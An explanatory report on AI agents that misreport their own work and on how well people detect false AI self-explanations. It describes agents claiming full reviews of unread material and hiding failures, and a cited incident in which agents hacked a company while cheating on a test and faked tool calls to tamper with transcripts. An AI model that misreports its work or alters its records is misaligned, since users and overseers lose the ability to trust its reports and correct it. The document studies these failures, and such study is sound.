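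### What the companies measure

AI companies test models for false reports before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a test in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

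Something had gone wrong in every session, so this is the rate of false reports among failures. It fell by about 60 percentage points between Sonnet 4.6 and the later models, so language models don't inevitably misreport failed work. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and did no better. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also lists dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

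Yet when Fable 5 left a review incomplete in OverclaimBench, it misled the user 75% of the time. The two evaluations require the model to notice different things. A failing test leaves an error message in the session, but to notice an unread file, the agent has to compare what it opened with what the user asked it to open. Summarising a session may also be easier than admitting one's own shortcut, and Anthropic may have trained its models on situations like those in its own evaluation. A model that rarely misreports in one evaluation may still do so often in another.

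Records of everyday use at Anthropic also show weaknesses that the summary test doesn't capture. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports six recurring kinds of failure that the company found in 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

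Later models have not improved on every measure of honesty. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best results of any of its models on an automated audit of behaviour. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, and the model made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. The later Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 on the audit but slightly worse than Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, though this is a different fault from misreporting its own work.

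OpenAI also looks for the problem. Its card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding, according to Smyth and colleagues. Each company chooses its own tests, so their results can't show whose agents report more honestly.

### Why agents misreport what they could look up

The most widely suggested cause is that training rewards agents for seeming to succeed. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to reading half the files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues also describe how the problem could arise without any grading mistakes. If training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, the models would never have learned to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished it. False reports would appear only later, on tasks tedious enough for models to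 skip some of the work.

OpenAI's diagnosis of o3 supports the first version, but nobody has tested whether such rewards caused the results in OverclaimBench. The GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI's remedy for o3, and they still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may still have helped on some kinds of task. But OpenAI had rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible, and reading 240 proofs is possible but tedious. A model could learn to admit that it can't do a task without learning to admit that it left tedious work unfinished. OpenAI has since experimented with rewarding confessions separately, in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025).

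Letting graders read the whole transcript would help only if agents can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their records and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

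Missing signals are most plausible as an explanation for the results on failed tools, where the same model's rate of dishonesty ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on how the failure appeared. They would also explain why Fable 5 did so well on Anthropic's test and so badly on OverclaimBench. But they can't explain the email about the handbook, because that agent had already noted the problem in its reasoning.

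Losing track over a long task is a less convincing explanation. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, which gives it some support. But agents in OverclaimBench that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing count doesn't explain why an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 would claim to have reviewed them all.

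Agents can also give false reports when there is almost nothing to keep track of. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof that contained a faulty step. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one was the only step without one. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of checking the proof it was given. A model that knows more mathematics might be more prone to this error, because it would recognise more arguments.

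A simple experiment could help show whether agents falsely claim full reviews because they don't notice what they skipped or because they were rewarded for seeming to succeed. Software already tracks which files an agent has opened, so it could show the agent a list of the unopened ones just before it writes its report. If agents then disclosed the gaps, most of their false claims probably came from not noticing them. If they still claimed to have reviewed everything, the rewards would be the likelier cause, and making the agents more capable would do little to fix the problem.

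## Do people trust more capable models' accounts of themselves, and can they spot the errors?

A user who has watched a model fix a bug or fill in a tax form correctly has some reason to believe what it says next. If the model then explains why it did the task that way, the user may assume that a model that is usually right about the world is probably right about itself. Experiments show that people accept fluent explanations too easily, but most of these experiments measured trust in a model's answers. There is little direct evidence that people trust a model's self-reports more because the model is more capable.

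### When the inference is sound

Inferring from a model's good work that its self-reports are accurate is reasonable when both depend on the same ability. For example, an agent that reads error messages well will fix more bugs and also notice more failed tests. The inference also works when a model decides for the reasons a competent person would, because a plausible explanation is then usually faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together and that larger models tended to do better, though the sample was small and another model judged the plausibility.

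Skill at a task doesn't show that a model can accurately explain how it does it when the explanation needs information that the skill doesn't supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly but misdescribed its method. Users won't necessarily learn this from experience. A crash alerts them to a faulty program, but nothing alerts them when a model gives the wrong reason for a right answer, so they can see hundreds of answers confirmed without ever testing an explanation.

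Even so, trusting the model is often reasonable. Users can't read activations and rarely have time to run experiments, so the model's own account may be the only one they have. That account is also often useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations from all 18 models helped predict what each model would do next.

People can also lose accuracy by second-guessing a model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people answered difficult multiple-choice questions with a model's help. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that relying too little on a model can do as much harm as relying too much, and cites work in which people hesitated to accept predictions far more accurate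 than human ones.

This is a good defence of believing a routine report. It gives no assurance that the user will notice the false ones.

### What makes people accept a wrong answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

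| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

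Visible contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap.

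Theta's explanations gave reasons to think an answer was correct rather than describing how a model had arrived at it, a distinction Kim and colleagues draw themselves. The claim that people would accept a fluent self-explanation just as readily is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The finding about sources applies only partly to self-explanations. People can check an agent's report of its actions against a transcript, but they can't use a web page to confirm why a model rejected a loan application.

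In a study closer to a test of self-reports, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people across their main experiments read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, people rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

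In one experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their internal probabilities. People believed these self-reports, and their confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people act on models' self-reports, at least those about confidence, which helps only if the reports are accurate. In *Seeing the reasoning*, a study of 68 people, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise found that expressions of certainty raised trust and those of uncertainty lowered it.

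### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

Many services now show users a reasoning trace or a summary of one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave five groups of 25 people difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

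| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for seeing how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they were not R1's account of its own reasoning. Yet the last column shows that people rated them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. People's sense that they understand a model's reasoning is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

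People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer, a format similar to what Sarkar proposed chatbots should offer. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that improved judgement of both right and wrong answers, but in their own figures summaries also improved both, though by less. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be chance. The figures also contain no evidence that full traces made people accept more wrong answers than they would have with no explanation.

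A larger experiment found that summaries of an AI model's reasoning made people trust the model more without helping them solve more problems. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with an AI model to consult. People who saw the summaries rated their trust at 3.83 out of 5 and solved 6.11 problems on average, while people who saw only answers rated their trust at 3.61 and solved 6.18.

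People who saw full traces solved only 5.46 problems on average, but they used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer, so the traces may not be the reason. All three groups thought they had solved about eight. People's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

### The errors people miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those that omitted an important premise or step. Since 15.5% of people also reported an error in explanations that had none, even the figure for omissions overstates how well people detect them.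 Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change their stated trust.

When a model gives a false account of itself, the error is often an omission. For example, a reasoning trace leaves out the professor's hint, a loan explanation leaves out the postcode, or a report leaves out the files the agent never opened. Applying Park and colleagues' figure to such cases is an extrapolation, and probably an optimistic one, because their readers had both the picture and the text and could see what was missing. Someone reading a loan explanation can see the postcode on the form but can't tell that it changed the decision.

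*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) comes closest to testing trust in self-explanations. Participants imagined a reporter getting help with a headline. Some of the explanations they saw were meant to describe the model's reasoning, while for others the model had been told to lie about it. People trusted the lies less when they could compare several explanations, but not when they rated one alone, which is how users normally see them. The study assumed that the honest explanations matched the model's real reasoning, so it didn't measure how well people detect sincere mistakes.

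Faulty logic is one of the few clues within an explanation that it is false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge true and false statements before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did, but people found them less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. If stronger models make fewer logical errors, their false explanations will contain fewer clues.

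### Whether capability makes errors harder to catch

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, up to GPT-4. The early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle, while the later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the output often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could tell were hard. Their checks were reliable only for easy sums and a range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

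That study is now out of date because it left out models that reason at length or use tools. It showed that people miss many errors, but it did not show that they miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. In the same year, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, concluded that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help.

Later evidence partly favours stronger models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated how often people would rely on a model's confidently worded wrong answers. It multiplied each model's rate of overconfidence by the rate at which people relied on its confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's figure could be lower only because it was confidently wrong less often, so the comparison doesn't show that people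 would catch more of its errors.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of believing that a model is intelligent. To test this, a researcher could show two groups the same self-explanation, telling one that it came from a leading model and the other that it came from an outdated one. The evidence so far is indirect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing among the features that make a model seem authoritative, and the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A more capable model can produce all of these more easily, whether or not its account is true.

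Suppose 10% of a weaker model's self-reports are false, and its user catches 60% of those. Suppose only 5% of a stronger model's self-reports are false, but they are so convincing that the user catches just 10% of them. The user would then miss more false reports from the stronger model (4.5% of all its self-reports) than from the weaker one (4%).

| Per 1,000 self-reports (invented figures) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
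|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 50 |
| False and caught | 60 | 5 |
| False and believed | 40 | 45 |

The stronger model makes half as many false reports, but the user ends up believing slightly more false ones, 4.5% of all reports instead of 4%. If the user caught more than 20% of the stronger model's false reports, they would end up with fewer false beliefs than with the weaker model. At the 39.4% catch rate that Park and colleagues measured for omissions, only about 3% of the stronger model's reports would be false and believed. Nobody has measured these rates for self-reports, so the example shows only that a falling error rate doesn't guarantee fewer false beliefs.

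### What users can check for themselves

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) advises testing a model's self-reports against independent evidence before acting on them, and warns that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none. Which evidence counts as independent depends on what the model is reporting.

The transcript is the best evidence for checking an agent's report of its actions. To find omissions, it is better to start from the original request than from the report, and look for each thing the agent was supposed to do. Many people won't make this effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them, though those who opened one may also have been more careful in general.

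A user can check a model's explanation of a decision by rerunning the request with one detail changed. Someone who suspects that a postcode affected a loan decision can submit the same application with a different postcode, in a new conversation so that the model doesn't see its first answer. Researchers use larger versions of this counterfactual test. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) systematically checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones its explanations mention.

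One rerun proves little, because answers vary by chance and even irrelevant changes to the prompt can alter them. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites work in which adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt could make a model less accurate. So the user should run each version several times and include a change that shouldn't affect the answer, for comparison. Suppose the model rejects the original application in nine runs out of ten, a lightly reworded one in eight, and one with a new postcode in only two. The postcode probably affects the decision, even if the model's explanation never mentions it. But this method can only test causes that the user thinks of.

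A user can also give a fresh session the transcript and the final report, and ask which claims the transcript doesn't support. A session given only the result won't have the reasons for the earlier session's decisions. The new session may also share the first one's blind spots, and switching to another company's model doesn't fully solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using models from different families made their errors less correlated but didn't remove the blind spot they shared.

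Questioning the model again in the same conversation is an even weaker check. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues encouraged 16 people to challenge ChatGPT or ask it for more detail. The participants kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself. Thinking about the problem first may help more. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the people who accepted the fewest wrong suggestions tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the model's response.

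Users can't directly observe how confident a model is, but regular users can record how often its answers are right when they come with a statement of certainty and when they come with a statement of doubt. If the two rates are about the same, those statements don't help users decide which answers to check.
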